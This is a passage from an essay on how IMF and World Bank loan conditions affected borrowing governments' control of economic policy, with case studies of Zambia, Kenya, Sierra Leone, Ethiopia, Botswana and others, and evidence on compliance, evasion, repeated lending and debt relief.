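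Protests in Zambia reversed a cut in food subsidies and helped to remove a president, but they did not secure the subsidies for good. In December 1986 the government cut the subsidy on maize meal, the country's staple food, and the price of the better grade more than doubled. People rioted in the mining towns, at least 15 died, and President Kenneth Kaunda restored the subsidy. In June 1990 he raised the price again, and riots in the capital added to the pressure for multi-party elections. Kaunda, who had ruled for 27 years, lost the 1991 election to Chiluba, whose government then abolished the food subsidies.

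People who protested also suffered heavily for it. Ibhawoh (1999) argues in *Structural Adjustment, Authoritarianism and Human Rights in Africa* that adjustment made repression worse, because governments that could no longer offer jobs and subsidies relied more on the police. He doesn't claim that adjustment created authoritarian rule, which in most of these countries was much older.

Kenya is the clearest recent case. William Ruto won the presidency in 2022 as the champion of poor traders and workers. The state he took over was borrowing from the Fund and would soon spend more than a third of its revenue on interest. Much of that interest was on loans that earlier governments had taken from commercial lenders and China. Ruto raised taxes in 2023. In 2024 his government proposed a finance bill that would have raised another 346 billion shillings, about 2.7 billion dollars, and helped the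 government meet the deficit targets in its programme with the Fund.

Young Kenyans organised against the bill online and then in the streets. The government dropped several proposed taxes, including those on bread and motor vehicles, but parliament passed the amended bill on 25 June 2024. Protesters broke into the parliament building that day, and police shot at the crowds. The next day, Ruto refused to sign the bill. By 1 July the national human rights commission had counted 39 deaths.

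The protesters had stopped the taxes, but the budget gap remained. Ruto proposed to fill it with 177 billion shillings of spending cuts and 169 billion of extra borrowing. He also dismissed almost all his ministers. In December 2024 parliament passed a new tax law that revived several of the rejected measures.

The Fund kept lending to Kenya after the protests over the bill. In October 2024 its board completed two delayed reviews and released about 606 million dollars. In March 2025, however, the Fund and the government agreed not to go ahead with the programme's last review, so Kenya gave up the remaining money and asked for a new programme. The government avoided large tax increases in its 2025 finance bill, which suggests that it remembered the protests. Dozens more people died in June and July 2025, when Kenyans marched on the anniversary of the storming of parliament and again two weeks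 later. The next general election is due in August 2027.

Kenya's protests fit the taxation argument fairly well, since a demand for more tax brought people into the streets to ask what the government did with their money. The protests also show the limits of a veto. The crowds could reject one way of closing the deficit, but they couldn't cancel the interest payments, and people who opposed the tax had no way to choose between spending cuts and more debt.

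### When outside pressure helped citizens

In many countries, the government had not represented its people even before lenders gained influence over policy. The Bank made this argument in a 1989 report on Africa, which Beckman summarises and then criticises in *Empowerment or Repression?* According to the Bank, leaders relied on patronage to stay in power, and officials served their own interests without fear of being held to account. Rulers could hand out favours such as licences, cheap credit and jobs in state companies. If a lender insisted on published audits or an end to import licences, the ruler might have fewer favours to hand out, while ordinary people lost nothing.

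That is a good reason not to treat every loss of control by a government as a loss for its citizens. A dictator who resisted privatisation might be protecting hospital workers or a relative's monopoly. The cashew tax was also somewhat ambiguous, because it helped factory workers at the expense of farmers.

Some defenders of adjustment even argued that governments needed to be tough, because reform would anger the people who lived off state protection. Ibhawoh reports a strong reply from the scholars Bangura and Gibbon, who found that in practice governments turned their police on workers, the urban poor and an impoverished middle class, who were hardly privileged insiders. Beckman thought that resistance to adjustment did more for democracy than adjustment did. The unions' part in bringing down Kaunda supports his view, at least for Zambia.

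Donors sometimes used their money to help voters. In November 1991 they suspended new aid to Kenya, and within weeks President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties. They froze aid to Malawi in 1992, and its president for life, Hastings Banda, lost a referendum on one-party rule in 1993 and an election in 1994. *Donors versus Dictators*, a doctoral thesis that covers both countries from 1989 to 2003, concludes that aid conditions were generally effective in producing multi-party elections. Churches, lawyers and strikers were also pressing for these elections, so donors were not solely responsible, but without the aid freezes Kenyans and Malawians would probably have waited longer for them.

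Donors were less reliable after the elections. In Malawi they often threatened to withhold aid when the government violated civil liberties, but they frequently acted on the threat only if they were also worried about how the government was running the economy.

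## Consent, refusal and evasion by borrowing governments

Ministers signed all of these loan agreements, and no lender could make a government take the money. Governments also broke many of the promises they signed. These facts make it harder to argue that the lenders took control of economic policy.

### The argument from consent

Krasner treats a loan with conditions as a contract, which sovereign states make all the time. Zormelo develops the legal side of this argument, holding that an international organisation infringes its members' sovereignty only if it exceeds the powers they gave it. States join the Fund voluntarily and accept its articles on joining. A 1969 amendment gave loan conditions explicit legal status, and the Fund's 1979 guidelines set out which kinds it could use. As long as a condition stays within these rules, the borrower has accepted it in principle by joining and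 in detail by signing. States have a duty to keep their promises, and a government that dislikes the terms can turn down the loan.

Zormelo concedes that many governments had nowhere else to borrow, or could borrow elsewhere only with the Fund's approval, and that they were usually desperate by the time they negotiated. He still calls their acceptance voluntary, because governments had often rejected loans over the conditions or failed to keep to the terms. The rejections support his point, but the failures to comply don't, because a government too short of money to refuse a loan may agree to terms it doesn't intend to carry out.

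Williams calls this view of the contracts naive but says little about why. The reason is the aid dependence he describes, because a government that turned down the Fund risked losing much of its other aid too.

The two writers are partly answering different questions. Zormelo asks whether the lenders broke a rule, and deliberately leaves aside whether the system is fair. He is probably right about the rule. Whether governments controlled their own policy is a separate question, because the answer depends on what would have happened to a government that refused.

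It also matters who consented. Zormelo points out that loans bind later governments and future generations as well as the ministers who sign. He uses this to defend imposing conditions on tyrannical governments, but it also weakens his main argument. Zambians who were children in 1985 later had to help repay money that a one-party state had borrowed, on terms they had no chance to reject.

### Zambia's break with the Fund

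Zambia tested its freedom to refuse lenders' conditions more openly than most borrowing governments did. Metals, almost all copper, brought in well over 90 per cent of its foreign currency. Karmiloff estimates in *Industrialisation in Sub-Saharan Africa* that by 1986 a tonne of copper bought only about 40 per cent of the imports it had bought in the early 1970s.

In October 1985, under a programme with the Fund, Zambia began to auction foreign currency every week. Firms bid in kwacha, the national currency, and their bids set the exchange rate. The kwacha fell fast and prices rose. Simutanyi (1996), in *The politics of structural adjustment in Zambia*, reports that foreign commercial firms welcomed the auctions, while many manufacturers could not raise enough kwacha to bid. The central bank also ran short of dollars to sell, partly because donors were slow to deliver the money they had pledged.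 Some analysts blame the auctions' failure more on this shortage than on any lack of government commitment.

On 1 May 1987, after food riots and a wave of strikes, President Kaunda cancelled the programme. He said it had "brought pain, malnutrition and death to the people of Zambia". He fixed the exchange rate at 8 kwacha to the dollar, compared with 21 before, and brought back price controls. He also nationalised the private maize mills and limited debt payments to 10 per cent of export earnings. The Fund's office in Lusaka closed overnight.

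After these measures, a firm that exported 100 dollars' worth of goods received 800 kwacha instead of 2,100. Imports became cheaper for anyone the government allowed to buy dollars at the official rate. *Buchizya the Unexpected One and the Future of Zambia* (1990), a briefing from the South African Institute of International Affairs, puts Zambia's export earnings at about 1.05 billion dollars in 1988 and its foreign debt at 7 billion in 1989. On those figures, the limit on debt payments would have allowed only about 105 million dollars a year, or 1.5 per cent of the debt.

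Zambia gave up less of the Fund's own money than it might seem. A British minister said in an answer recorded in Hansard (1990) that Zambia's last arrangement with the Fund, agreed in February 1986, had lasted two months, and that the country had been behind on its payments since June of that year. A country in arrears could not draw on a Fund loan, so the Fund had stopped lending to Zambia almost a year before Kaunda's speech.

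The Fund now moved towards declaring Zambia ineligible for further loans. In July 1987 the director who spoke for Zambia asked the board for more time, according to *Digging a Hole, Filling It In*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. Directors with 47 per cent of the votes supported him and directors with 42 per cent opposed him, which gave Zambia two more months. It became ineligible on 30 September, when it owed the Fund more than 370 million dollars in late payments.

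The loss of other money hurt Zambia more. A confidential British government paper from 1987, held in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, noted that Kaunda's new plan assumed generous help from donors, but that help did not come. Simutanyi writes that even the Scandinavian countries had to withhold loans while Zambia had no formal relationship with the Fund. In April 1988 Chris Patten, the British minister for overseas aid, told parliament that a programme agreed with the Fund was essential to Zambia's recovery (Hansard, 1988).

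The economy nevertheless grew by 6.2 per cent in 1988. In *Zambia's IMF break*, a newspaper column written long after he left office, Kaunda (2007) credited his policy for this growth. Others credit good rains and a bumper maize harvest. The growth did not last, and in June 1989 the government lifted price controls on all consumer goods except maize to qualify for a Fund loan. In early 1990 it wrote a three-year policy plan with the Fund's help, and a programme monitored by the Fund followed in March. Kaunda blamed "the various measures against us" and said his government had had little choice but to return to the Fund.

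### Did donors or bad policies force Zambia back?

Kaunda's explanation leaves out his own policies. An exchange rate of 8 kwacha discouraged exports and would have cost Zambia dollars even if every donor had stayed. After taking power in 1986, Uganda's new government similarly dropped parts of an earlier IMF programme and fixed the exchange rate again. Inflation passed 200 per cent in 1987, and the government asked the IMF for an agreement. An IMF evaluation attributes the inflation to the change of policy, though the IMF is not a neutral judge of what happens to governments that leave its programmes.

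Researchers also disagree about whether Zambia had to break off the reforms. Bates and Collier (1995), in *The Politics and Economics of Policy Reform in Zambia*, argue that the reforms were sustainable at first in purely economic terms. Colclough, in *Zambian Adjustment Strategy*, thinks the country could not bear their speed and severity, particularly the sudden changes in people's incomes after the government freed the exchange rate. These views are compatible if the problem was political. A month after the break, one of the Fund's regional chiefs said, in what Karmiloff calls a muted "mea culpa", that the Fund had gone on believing that copper prices would recover and make the reforms painless.

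Countries with large arrears to the Fund were slow to regain access to its loans. The IMF's *Carrots and Sticks*, a later chapter of its history, describes a scheme that the Fund created for them in 1990. For a few years, a country followed policies that the Fund monitored and paid enough to stop its arrears from growing. Meanwhile it earned "rights" to a future loan roughly equal to those arrears, and friendly donors covered its other needs. It then borrowed from another lender for a day or two, paid off the Fund, received a new Fund loan and used that to repay the short-term lender.

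Zambia completed this process in December 1995, when it cleared arrears of more than three times its quota. By then it had accepted the Fund's supervision for several years without getting a new loan from it. When Kaunda asked in June 1991 to postpone a cut in the maize subsidy until after that year's election, the Fund refused, and the financing stopped.

Zambia could refuse, and did so for about two years. It then returned to much the same policies, owing the Fund more than before, including over a billion dollars of arrears by 1990. This supports Williams on the practical value of consent, although one case can't settle the matter. Zambia owed the Fund more than any other African country, and a government with smaller debts might have held out longer.

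### How many conditions governments met

Most governments that disliked their conditions signed without publicly objecting, then did some of what they had promised. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that, in programmes from 1995 to 2004, governments met only about half of their structural conditions on time. Programmes averaged 17 of these conditions a year, so a typical government would have met eight or nine by the deadline and presumably some of the others later.

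Governments did better on taxes and the management of public spending than on privatisation and reform of the wider public sector. One likely reason is that a finance ministry can change its own budget procedures, while selling a railway requires another ministry's cooperation, a buyer and often parliament's approval. The evaluators concluded that a condition had a chance of success only if both the economic team and the ministry responsible wanted it. Aid officials call this "ownership", meaning a government's commitment to the policies it carries out and its part in writing them.

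The office also found only a weak link between meeting the conditions and later progress on reform. A government could meet a condition by delivering a draft law, for example, even if parliament never passed it. The IMF's staff objected that a programme should be judged by whether it reached its own goals, such as rebuilding reserves, and whether those gains lasted. That is a reasonable way to judge a loan, but it does not show whether lenders could change a country's institutions.

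Williams argues that governments were also able to resist carrying out the World Bank's conditions. He cites as support *Aid and Power* (1991), a detailed study of the Bank's adjustment loans by Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye.

A compliance rate is a crude measure of control. A government that already planned to cut a tariff gives nothing up by meeting a condition to cut it, and a government may miss a target because it has no money. According to the IMF's history, Somalia kept to its economic programme remarkably well in 1985 and 1986. It still fell behind on its debts repeatedly. It had needed about 100 million dollars from donors for 1985, but they offered 80 million, mostly in goods, and the Fund's staff expected only 55 million to arrive that year.

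### How governments avoided conditions

Delay was the simplest method. In January 1986 the Fund's board warned Sierra Leone that it would become ineligible for loans in March unless it paid its arrears. The government agreed in February to let the market set the value of its currency, the leone, from the middle of March, and the board gave it until May. The government then put off the change until after elections at the end of May. It paid the Fund 3 million dollars just before the March board meeting. Before the next meeting, the finance minister promised another 4.8 million from a diamond sale in Antwerp. The money never came, and the government sacked the minister, who had apparently made the promise without its approval.

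After the elections the government did free the exchange rate, and in September it paid off its arrears. The Fund approved two new loans in November. But hardly anyone brought foreign currency to the official auctions, and the government went back to setting the rate itself. By January 1987 it was in arrears again. The board declared Sierra Leone ineligible in April 1988, two years after its original deadline.

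This was partly evasion and partly weakness. The government expected the devaluation to raise import prices and cause unrest, so it had a serious reason to wait for the election. It also could not control the black market through which most of the country's export earnings disappeared. A lender in Washington could not easily tell how much of the failure was deliberate, and the government had no incentive to say.

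Honduras exploited the differences between lenders. The Fund wanted it to devalue the lempira, which had stood at two to the dollar for more than half a century, and the government resisted. In August 1988 Honduras borrowed from the United States and Mexico to clear its debts to the World Bank. The Bank then released an adjustment loan while Honduras still owed money to the Fund, which annoyed several of the Fund's directors. In November Honduras paid off the Fund as well. It fell behind again five days later, but the repayment had forced the Fund to start over with its procedure for declaring Honduras ineligible.

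Williams describes a related tactic, in which a government told the Fund and the Bank that their conditions contradicted each other, as they sometimes did. The tactic became harder to use once donors began to coordinate their demands.

A government could also reverse a reform after the money had arrived. Somalia got a new Fund agreement in June 1987 and went back to fixing its exchange rate in September. The easiest measures to reverse are those a ministry can change by decree, such as exchange rates and price controls. A factory sale is much harder to undo, so a government that dislikes privatisation does better to delay it.

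Several countries gave the Fund false information in the 1990s, some deliberately and some through carelessness. The Fund had never had a serious problem of this kind before and had to invent procedures for it. All these methods of evasion relied on governments knowing more than their lenders about what was happening in the country. People might not have that advantage over an AI-run institution.

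In *African Economies and the Politics of Permanent Crisis* (2001), the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle called the usual result partial reform. He argued that African governments carried out enough of a programme to keep aid coming, but in ways that protected the networks of favours their leaders relied on. If a programme calls for a smaller budget and fewer state companies, for example, a president can cut the money for rural clinics, keep his supporters on the payroll and sell one of the companies to his brother-in-law. The lenders can then report progress on both goals, even though neither they nor the country's voters chose the resulting policy.

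Partial reform is therefore a poor substitute for control over policy. It let rulers keep some things they valued, but rulers had to pretend to follow one policy while carrying out another, and they could hardly defend the real one in public.

### Why lenders kept paying

For several reasons, the Fund and the Bank often kept lending to governments that had broken half their promises, when a private bank would probably have stopped.

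One reason was hope. When the Fund's board approved a loan to Sierra Leone in February 1984, one director called the proposal "an act of faith on the part of management". The programme went off course within six months.

Lenders also wanted their money back. In April 1986 Somalia used short-term loans from American and Italian banks to clear its arrears to the Fund. On 16 May the Fund lent Somalia about 11 million dollars, all of which went straight to the banks. Another payment to the Fund was due the same day, and Somalia couldn't make it.

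Easterly (2004), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, suspects that the Fund and the Bank made many new loans so that governments could keep up payments on old ones. The alternative was to admit that the old loans had gone bad. In 1990, long-standing arrears reached nearly 14 per cent of the Fund's outstanding credit, and its members complained that money that was not repaid could not be lent to other borrowers.

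Other lenders, who relied on the Fund's approval, also pressed it to stay involved. Easterly cites a 2002 internal evaluation that found half of the Fund's outstanding loans had gone to "prolonged users", countries that had spent at least seven years out of ten in its programmes.

Some governments also kept receiving loans because they were Western allies. Easterly calls Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko one of the more notorious cases, with nine adjustment loans despite an abysmal record. IMF staff knew by the late 1970s how much money was disappearing through what an internal memorandum called "the spending habits of the President". But European companies had interests in Zaire's minerals, Western governments wanted its support in the Cold War, and few of them saw anyone who could replace Mobutu. The Fund also avoided judgments about domestic politics in those years, according to the IMF's history,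 and in Zaire this protected Mobutu.

Politics could also hurt a borrower. Panama had a good record with the Fund until the United States turned against its military ruler, Manuel Noriega, and froze Panamanian assets and payments from American companies. The government then had no money to pay the Fund. In June 1989 the board declared Panama ineligible. Directors with 25 per cent of the votes supported the motion, directors with 10 per cent opposed it, and most of the others took no position.

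All this made threats to stop lending less believable. A finance minister who had seen a neighbour miss targets and get another loan could reasonably expect the same. Lenders seem to have tolerated broken promises more easily than open refusal, at least for a time. Sierra Leone got new loans after two years of missed deadlines, while Zambia got nothing new from the Fund for eight years after its break. But Sierra Leone also became ineligible to borrow from the Fund, only seven months after Zambia did.

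### What repeated loans achieved

The first adjustment loans were supposed to support three to five years of reform. By Easterly's count, Argentina received 30 adjustment loans from the Fund and the Bank between 1980 and 1999, and Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire received 26 each. The twenty heaviest borrowers averaged 19 loans and spent about two thirds of the period in Fund programmes. Countries that had received many loans were no less likely to get another than countries that had received few.

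None of the twenty countries achieved reasonable growth while also controlling all the main policy distortions. Easterly's list of distortions includes high inflation, an overvalued currency, large deficits and a wide gap between the official and black-market prices of the dollar. The table shows averages from each country's first adjustment loan to 1999.

| Country | Loans | Growth in income per person, % a year | Main remaining problem |
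|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 30 | 1.0 | Inflation averaging 164% |
| Ghana | 26 | 1.2 | Inflation averaging 32% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 26 | −1.4 | Currency overvalued by 62% |
| Morocco | 22 | 1.1 | Slow growth |
| Uganda | 20 | 2.3 | Black-market dollars 96% dearer than official ones |
| Pakistan | 20 | 2.7 | Budget deficits of 6.9% of output |
| Zambia | 18 | −2.1 | Currency overvalued by 135% |

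Some of these averages hide later improvement. Uganda's inflation and black-market problems mostly ended after 1992, by which time it had received 14 loans. Even so, no country in the group reached the 3.3 per cent growth that the World Bank projected in 1983 for developing countries in general.

Countries borrow because they are in trouble, so poor results among heavy borrowers don't prove that the loans failed. Easterly answers that if a country has to borrow eighteen times, the loans have probably not been effective. If recovery simply took many loans, the country should at least improve from one to the next.

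To look for such an improvement, he recorded whether each country had a severe distortion in a given year, such as inflation above 40 per cent. About half of the borrowers did, whether they had received a few loans or many. He then estimated that the chance of a severe distortion fell by 1.4 percentage points with each additional loan, but this did not account for the general improvement in developing countries' policies over time. Once he allowed for this trend, the chance fell by 2.8 points a year regardless of how much a country had borrowed, and the effect of an additional loan was indistinguishable from zero.

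This method still can't rule out that the countries with the worst prospects received the most loans. Easterly therefore used political links with powerful countries, such as United Nations voting patterns and colonial history, to pick out lending that had little to do with a country's economic performance. He detected no effect of this lending on policies or growth. But the links predicted lending only weakly, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The working-paper version, *What did Structural Adjustment Adjust?* (2005), had found a small but significant improvement in some policies and none in others.

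Other studies disagree about the effect on growth. A 1992 World Bank study estimated that adjustment lending had raised growth by four percentage points a year in middle-income countries and two in poor ones. Two later studies found that the Fund's lending reduced growth. Mexico received 20 loans, and its income per person grew by 0.4 per cent a year. Easterly points out that, by the Bank's estimate, it would have shrunk by 3.6 per cent a year for well over a decade without the loans, which is possible but hard to believe.

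Many borrowers still couldn't manage their debts after the lending. Of 18 low-income countries that borrowed heavily under adjustment, 17 later qualified for the debt relief scheme that the Fund and the Bank set up for poor countries, compared with 8 of the 17 countries that borrowed less.

### Domestic politics and the later recovery

Domestic politics might explain which countries reformed, even if the number of loans doesn't. The economists David Dollar and Jakob Svensson examined reform programmes supported by the World Bank and concluded that political conditions in the borrowing country largely determined which ones succeeded, and that the Bank's own efforts made little difference. Similarly, a World Bank study quoted by Easterly found that ten African countries that had all received large amounts of aid had "ended up with vastly different policies".

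Two Zambian governments dealt with the same lenders and mostly the same conditions, but differed in their commitment to reform. Kaunda's party never fully backed the reforms of the 1980s, and Simutanyi argues that its leaders would not defend a programme they did not believe in. Chiluba's government, which had won an election and meant to carry out the conditions, took over the package that Kaunda had agreed in 1990. In December 1991 it removed a subsidy and doubled the price of the better grade of maize meal, without any organised protest.

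Commitment still did not guarantee success. By December 1993, 8,500 textile workers had lost their jobs as cheap imports and second-hand clothes filled the shops. Zambia's dismal average in the table also includes Chiluba's years.

Easterly has since come to view the reforms themselves more favourably. In a 2019 paper, which he summarised for the Cato Institute, he found that the extreme policies of the 1980s and early 1990s had mostly disappeared. He also found that growth had recovered in Africa and Latin America after 2000, and had generally improved most where policies had improved most. He now thinks that he and other critics judged the reforms too early, before many governments had finished them and before there was enough evidence on growth.

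The newer findings are consistent with Easterly's earlier result about the loans, because governments may have given up very high inflation and black markets in currency for reasons of their own. His possible explanations include better-trained policymakers, a worldwide trend towards reform and a delayed effect of the lenders' advice. He says nobody has worked out which of these caused the change, or whether the better policies caused the growth. If the advice did matter, the lenders influenced governments more through persuasion than through their conditions, and being persuaded is much less clearly a loss of control.

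### What the lenders controlled

The lenders had most control over the agenda. Under Kaunda, Zambians argued about whether to have structural adjustment at all. By 1996, Simutanyi writes, the main groups accepted that it was necessary and argued about its speed and the order of the measures. Their acceptance was partly sincere, since business groups had wanted many of the reforms for years, but the experience of 1987 to 1990 had also shown what they would lose by choosing an alternative. Lenders had similar control over the texts of the programmes, because a government that wanted money had to present one they would approve.

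The lenders' control over actual policy was patchier. It was greatest where a finance ministry or central bank could act alone and the Fund could check the result from a few figures, such as an exchange rate or a spending total. It was weaker when a reform needed the cooperation of other ministries, courts or companies. The lenders seem to have had very little control over results such as growth, exports and the ability to repay debt.

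A government that evaded conditions could delay a reform, water it down or reverse it later, but it could not finance a programme of its own, as Kaunda discovered in Zambia after 1987. Lenders' lack of control over policy therefore did not necessarily leave governments in control of it.

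## How some governments regained control

A government could choose its own policies only if it had money that did not depend on an agreement with the IMF, or if it owed and spent much less. After the 1990s, creditors cancelled many poor countries' debts, China began lending to them, and several richer borrowers built up large reserves. A few governments had never lost much control, including two that relied on aid about as heavily as Mozambique.

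### Botswana, Ethiopia and their donors

Between 2005 and 2007, a University of Oxford project studied how eight African governments dealt with donors, mainly by interviewing politicians and civil servants. The researchers asked how much of each government's policy was its own choice, how much was a compromise, and how much it had accepted only to get the money. *The Politics of Aid* (Fraser and Whitfield, 2008) compares the results and ranks the governments, and *Managing Aid Dependence* (Whitfield and Maipose, 2008) gives the same ranking. Whitfield edited the full studies as a book, also called *The Politics of Aid* (2009).

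| Country | Aid as a share of national income, 2005 | Government's control over policy |
|---|---|---|
| Botswana | under 1% | Strongest |
| Ethiopia | 17.4% | Strong |
| Rwanda | 27.1% | Medium |
| Mozambique | 20.7% | Weak |
| Zambia | 13.9% | Weak |
| Mali | 13.6% | Weak |
| Tanzania | 12.5% | Weak |
| Ghana | 10.6% | Weak |

The ranking is a judgement by researchers who thought African governments should have more control. But if it is even roughly right, the amount of aid a country received did not determine how much control its government kept.

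Botswana was once as dependent as Rwanda. *Moving away from aid* (Calleja and Prizzon, 2019) reports that aid averaged 25 per cent of national income in the years after independence in 1966, and that Britain's aid alone equalled half the government's budget. But the government wrote a national plan first and asked each donor to pick projects from it. It refused projects whose running costs it could not pay once the donor had left. It made donors put their staff inside its ministries, which prevented the separate project offices that drew accountants away from governments elsewhere. Foreign experts held ordinary technical posts, trained local staff and then handed over to them. A single ministry responsible for both finance and planning negotiated all the aid.

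Botswana also found diamonds. Aid kept rising during the 1970s but averaged only 13 per cent of national income, and by the 1980s the government was running large budget surpluses. The diamond money helps to explain why Botswana could keep refusing projects after the debt crisis began, when Zambia could not. It doesn't explain Botswana's rules for donors, which the government had adopted before the money arrived.

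Ethiopia had no diamonds, but its government still accepted the reforms it liked and turned down most of the others, according to Furtado and Smith (2007) in *Ethiopia: Aid, Ownership, and Sovereignty*. Furtado had worked for Canada's aid agency and Smith for the World Bank. For years donors urged Ethiopia to end the state's telephone monopoly, let private firms distribute fertiliser and admit foreign banks. The government kept the monopoly, continued to run most of the fertiliser trade and kept foreign banks out. It also gave donors very little say in its budget and was wary of their offers of advisers.

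Donors wanted Ethiopia to concentrate on primary schools, while the government also wanted universities and technical colleges. Aid for primary schools helped pay for both, because money the government would otherwise have spent on those schools could go to universities and colleges instead.

Several things made this easier for Ethiopia than for Ghana or Mali. Colonial rule had been brief, and a working civil service had survived a revolution. The Marxist government that fell in 1991 had been unable to borrow much from the West, so its successor did not urgently need debt relief from the Fund. Ethiopia was also an important ally of the United States. Donors had come and gone with each war and upheaval, so aid had paid for only 19 per cent of public spending on average since the mid-1970s, although the share had recently risen to between 25 and 40 per cent.

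In countries with little control over policy, lenders had often helped remove the staff who might have argued with them. Fraser and Whitfield report that the IMF and the World Bank pushed for the closure of planning departments in Mali and Zambia and tried to stop Ghana from re-establishing one. Zambia's finance ministry had a separate unit for each major donor, and Zambian negotiators still cited the donors' aid freeze of the late 1980s as a warning.

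After the 1994 genocide, Rwanda was in debt and lacked a strong civil service. Its new rulers reminded donors that some of them had backed the previous regime and others had failed to stop the killing. Britain and the United States became its main donors and kept giving aid even when Rwanda sent troops into the Democratic Republic of Congo. So a government could keep some control without a strong civil service if it had powerful donors that were unlikely to withdraw their aid.

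Fraser and Whitfield also stress confidence. They argue that the governments of Ethiopia and Rwanda were willing to risk losing aid because they did not expect donors to cut it. This is plausible but hard to test, since officials who have won several arguments with donors will sound confident in interviews whether or not confidence helped them win.

Ethiopia's and Rwanda's governments were also confident because they had much less to fear from voters than Ghana's ruling party, which could lose the next election and needed aid to pay for what it had promised. *Aid, Accountability, and Institution-Building in Ethiopia*, a working paper from a United Nations research institute, concludes that 40 billion dollars of aid between 1991 and 2012 reduced absolute poverty but also strengthened institutions that excluded the government's opponents. Only Botswana combined strong control of economic policy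 with regular multi-party elections, and the same party won all of them until 2024.

Even Ethiopia's control had limits. After the disputed election of 2005, when the government repressed protesters and jailed opposition leaders, donors withheld the roughly 375 million dollars they had planned to give in general budget support. Furtado and Smith write that the government could not meet its spending targets for public services as a result. Fraser and Whitfield think the donors' differing reactions cancelled out the effect on aid. Both could be right if total aid stayed steady while its most flexible part fell. Donors then designed a new programme to pay for basic services, with quarterly reviews.

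### Debt relief and the poverty reduction papers

In 1996 the Fund and the Bank set up a scheme to reduce the debts of heavily indebted poor countries. In 2005 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, agreed that the Fund, the Bank and the African Development Fund would cancel the remaining eligible debts owed to them by countries that completed the scheme. Zambia's foreign debt fell from about 7 billion dollars to less than 1 billion.

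Debt cancellation freed less money than the totals suggest. If a government owes 1,000 and pays 30 a year, cancelling the debt gives it only 30 more to spend each year. Whitfield and Maipose judge that the yearly savings were too small for major public investments. Governments benefited more because they no longer had to borrow to repay earlier loans, and because private investors became willing to lend to countries such as Ghana and Nigeria.

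To get debt relief, a government had to keep to a Fund programme and, from 1999, write a poverty reduction strategy paper, which was a plan for growth and public services. It consulted unions, businesses, charities and other groups on the plan, then presented it to the boards of the Fund and the Bank. The policies in the plan became the conditions for debt relief and new loans. Fraser and Whitfield think governments' bargaining power may have been weakest in these years, because so many of them badly wanted the relief. Governments accepted close supervision for several years so that they would need less of it later.

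The papers were meant to increase governments' "ownership" of their policies. Lenders hoped that ministers who wrote the plan themselves would argue for it at home instead of blaming it on the Fund.

But people used "ownership" to mean either that a government chose its policies or that it was committed to them, whoever chose them. According to Fraser, a 2005 World Bank review used the word to mean a high probability that a government would carry out reforms "even if there is internal opposition". By that definition, a president who forced a Bank reform through a hostile parliament would show a great deal of ownership.

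In practice the boards could still reject a paper, and everyone who helped write one knew it. The Bank's own evaluation raised concerns about how similar the papers were. During the consultations, donors urged governments to include their favourite projects, then complained that the results read like shopping lists. In Mozambique, 29 working groups that included donors met regularly. Some governments listed everything a donor might fund and kept the wording vague, hoping to have more choice once the money arrived.

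The papers could still be useful to a government that already had a plan. Ethiopia's government saw its first paper as another requirement to meet and mostly restated its existing strategy. Ministers and parliament discussed the second at length, and Furtado and Smith say Ethiopians saw it as their own creation.

In 2006 Fraser doubted claims that countries had taken ownership of their aid. He noted that admirers of the new approach kept citing the same five countries: Afghanistan, Vietnam, Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda. All except Vietnam, where aid was 4.5 per cent of national income, depended so heavily on foreign money or troops that the state might not have survived without them. He argued that in many countries donors still dominated decisions about how to spend aid, while denying that they wanted to or could.

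Tanzania was the most admired example of a government regaining control. A panel of independent researchers assessed how both the government and its donors behaved, and donors promised to reduce the burden on Tanzanian officials. Fraser objected that donors became this accommodating only after Tanzania stopped proposing policies they disliked.

Ethiopia and Rwanda also depended heavily on aid but still overruled donors on important questions, so heavy dependence alone doesn't prove Fraser's case. The country studies are better evidence. They found that the governments of Tanzania and Mozambique rarely introduced their own policies and spent most of their time responding to donors. Fraser helped write those studies, so they are not an independent check, but they are consistent with what Harrison had found in Tanzania's ministries a few years earlier.

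### Chinese loans, taxes and reserves

Angola used a Chinese loan to postpone an agreement with the Fund. After its civil war ended in 2002, donors wanted it to accept a programme monitored by the Fund, partly to see what happened to its oil revenue. The government disliked the programme's wider reforms, and some officials probably also wanted to keep the accounts hidden. In 2004 the government was close to agreeing when China's export-import bank lent it 2 billion dollars, to be repaid from oil.

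A year later Angola approached the Fund anyway. The finance minister said the Fund might lend 200 million dollars, as much as his government spent in a week. He wanted other creditors to reschedule about 10 billion dollars of debt, and some of them would not negotiate until the Fund had approved his policies. "We are looking for the seal of approval," he said. China had strengthened Angola's position in the talks, but it could not provide the approval these creditors required.

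Chinese loans generally came without demands to privatise or cut tariffs, and they paid for roads, power stations and other projects that Western donors had avoided. But most had to be repaid in foreign currency. Angola had to offer oil, and countries without oil had to earn the dollars some other way.

Tax revenue is safer because nobody can demand it back, but a very poor country needs a long time to raise enough of it. Furtado and Smith put Ethiopia's income at about 100 dollars a person. The government collected 16 per cent of that, or 16 dollars, while development aid came to 15 dollars a person. The government aimed to collect 17.8 per cent by 2010, which at the same income would have brought in less than 2 dollars more. To replace the aid, it would have had to nearly double its taxes or wait for the economy to grow. A note on Ethiopia published by SARPN, a southern African research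 network on poverty, found that aid seemed to be displacing domestic revenue, although Clist and Morrissey found no robust evidence that aid does this in general.

The countries of East Asia took a more expensive precaution by building up large foreign reserves. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea all had to borrow from the Fund during the financial crisis of 1997–98, and the loan conditions required extensive changes to their banks and companies. South Korea repaid the Fund in 2001, about three years early. Its reserves grew from around 20 billion dollars at the end of 1997 to more than 260 billion ten years later.

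With reserves like these, a country can get through a bad year without needing anyone's approval. To build them, it has to earn more foreign currency than it spends or attract it from investors, and few African countries could do either. Holding reserves also costs money. A government that borrows at 7 per cent and keeps the dollars in American bonds that pay 4 per cent loses 3 dollars a year on every 100. And a country that repays the Fund may have to borrow from it again. Argentina paid off its whole debt to the Fund in January 2006, then returned in 2018 for what was then the largest loan in the Fund's history.

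### The debt crises of the 2020s

In 2008 Ghana and Zambia looked ready to leave the group of countries with weak control over economic policy. Debt relief had cleared most of what they owed, export prices were high, and both were starting to argue with donors. Fraser and Whitfield warned that the economic conditions behind this change might not last.

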